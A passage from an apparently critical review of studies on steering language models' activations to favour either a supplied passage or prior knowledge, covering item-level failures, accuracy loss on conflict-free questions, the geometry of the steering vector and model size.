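An average gain shows little about any one question. Llama's 3.2-point gain on CounterFact could mean that steering changed about 3% of the answers, or that it moved 23% in the intended direction and 20% in the opposite direction. In the study of images, steering changed the preferred answer on fewer than half of the items. Lou and colleagues note that earlier work by Tan and colleagues found steering vectors in general to be brittle when the data change. The 32 positive results that Lou and colleagues report are encouraging by comparison, but they are all averages.

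The published examples include some failures. In one, the passage gave Kentucky as the country that borders both Belarus and Romania, while the model's own answer was Ukraine. With a small push towards the context, the response mentioned both Kentucky and Ukraine, but with a larger push it went back to "Ukraine". In another, a model was asked when the military last held a draft and was pushed towards its prior answer of 1973. It settled on 1975, which neither the context nor the prior supports. In a third, the singer named in the passage stayed in the response at every strength, although the correct singer also appeared once the push was strong enough.

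The Ukraine example shows that stronger steering doesn't always bring a response closer to the intended source. Anyone relying on steering would need to know how often this happens. Reporting the share of questions on which the intended answer became more probable, became less probable or stayed the same would be more useful here than another average.

### Accuracy when nothing conflicts

Lou and colleagues tested steering on questions with no conflicting passage in the prompt, since most questions a model receives involve no conflict. They used questions that the unsteered model answered correctly, and steering lowered accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

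| Dataset | Loss when steered towards prior | Loss when steered towards context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| MacNoise | 19.2 | 13.3 |
| MemoTrap | 15.8 | 8.9 |
| CounterFact | 11.2 | 8.3 |

The 100% comes from how they selected the questions, so any disturbance could only lower it. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the loss is specific to v.

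Steering towards the context hurts performance more than steering towards prior knowledge only on ParaConflict, although Lou and colleagues describe this as happening on some datasets. On the other three datasets, steering towards prior knowledge hurts performance more. This is strange if v represents a preference between the two, because a model given no passage already answers from prior knowledge, so steering it to do so should have no effect.

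How v is built suggests why it isn't. The vector equals a − b, where a is the average activation for bare questions and b is the average for questions with conflicting passages. With α = 1.6, steering moves the average conflicting prompt to b + 1.6(a − b), which is past a by 0.6 of the distance between the two averages. The average bare question moves from a to a point 1.6 times that distance beyond it, in a region that ordinary prompts may never reach. An edit that sets the coordinate to a fixed value, as Minder and colleagues' does, would avoid this particular problem because it moves both prompts to the same place along the direction.

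Whether constant steering towards prior knowledge raises overall accuracy depends on how common conflicts are. Assuming the MacNoise accuracy figures describe Llama, as the transfer results do, steering gains 13.8 points when there is a false passage and loses 19.2 when there isn't. If a share q of the questions come with a false passage, constant steering helps overall only when 13.8q is greater than 19.2(1 − q), which means q must be above 58%. On ParaConflict, where the gain is 68.1 points and the loss 2.0, q only has to exceed about 3%. The calculation is rough, because accuracy may fall less on questions with an accurate passage than on questions with no passage.

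For most uses, then, it would be better to steer only when a conflict is likely, which Minder and colleagues list as future work. Doing so would require a detector that works on unfamiliar material, and Bae and colleagues' results from moving probes from questions to code suggest that this isn't easy in small models.

### Larger models

All the models named in these four studies are small. Minder and colleagues steered models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Bae and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion, and the largest model in the study by Tang and colleagues has 11 billion. Lou and colleagues also tested four larger instruction-tuned models, which they don't name in the text. On most of these models and datasets, raising α again increased the share of prior answers and reduced the share of context answers. They report running each model on one graphics card with 80 GB of memory, at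 two bytes per parameter. If that includes the four larger models, each has fewer than 40 billion parameters.

Model size also affects how often a model defers to its context without steering. Bae and colleagues gave their models one-sentence claims such as "The capital of France is London". The 1B model accepted 47.7% of them and the 8B model only 0.5%. For claims about Olympic winners, a less familiar subject, the rates were 100% and 76.7%. With code, the two larger models followed the false notices more often than the smallest one did. Larger models therefore don't always rely more on what they learned in training, and a steering strength chosen for one size may be wrong for another.

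None of the four studies includes a frontier model. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which the developers of closed models don't give to outside users, so only the developers could run the test on those models.
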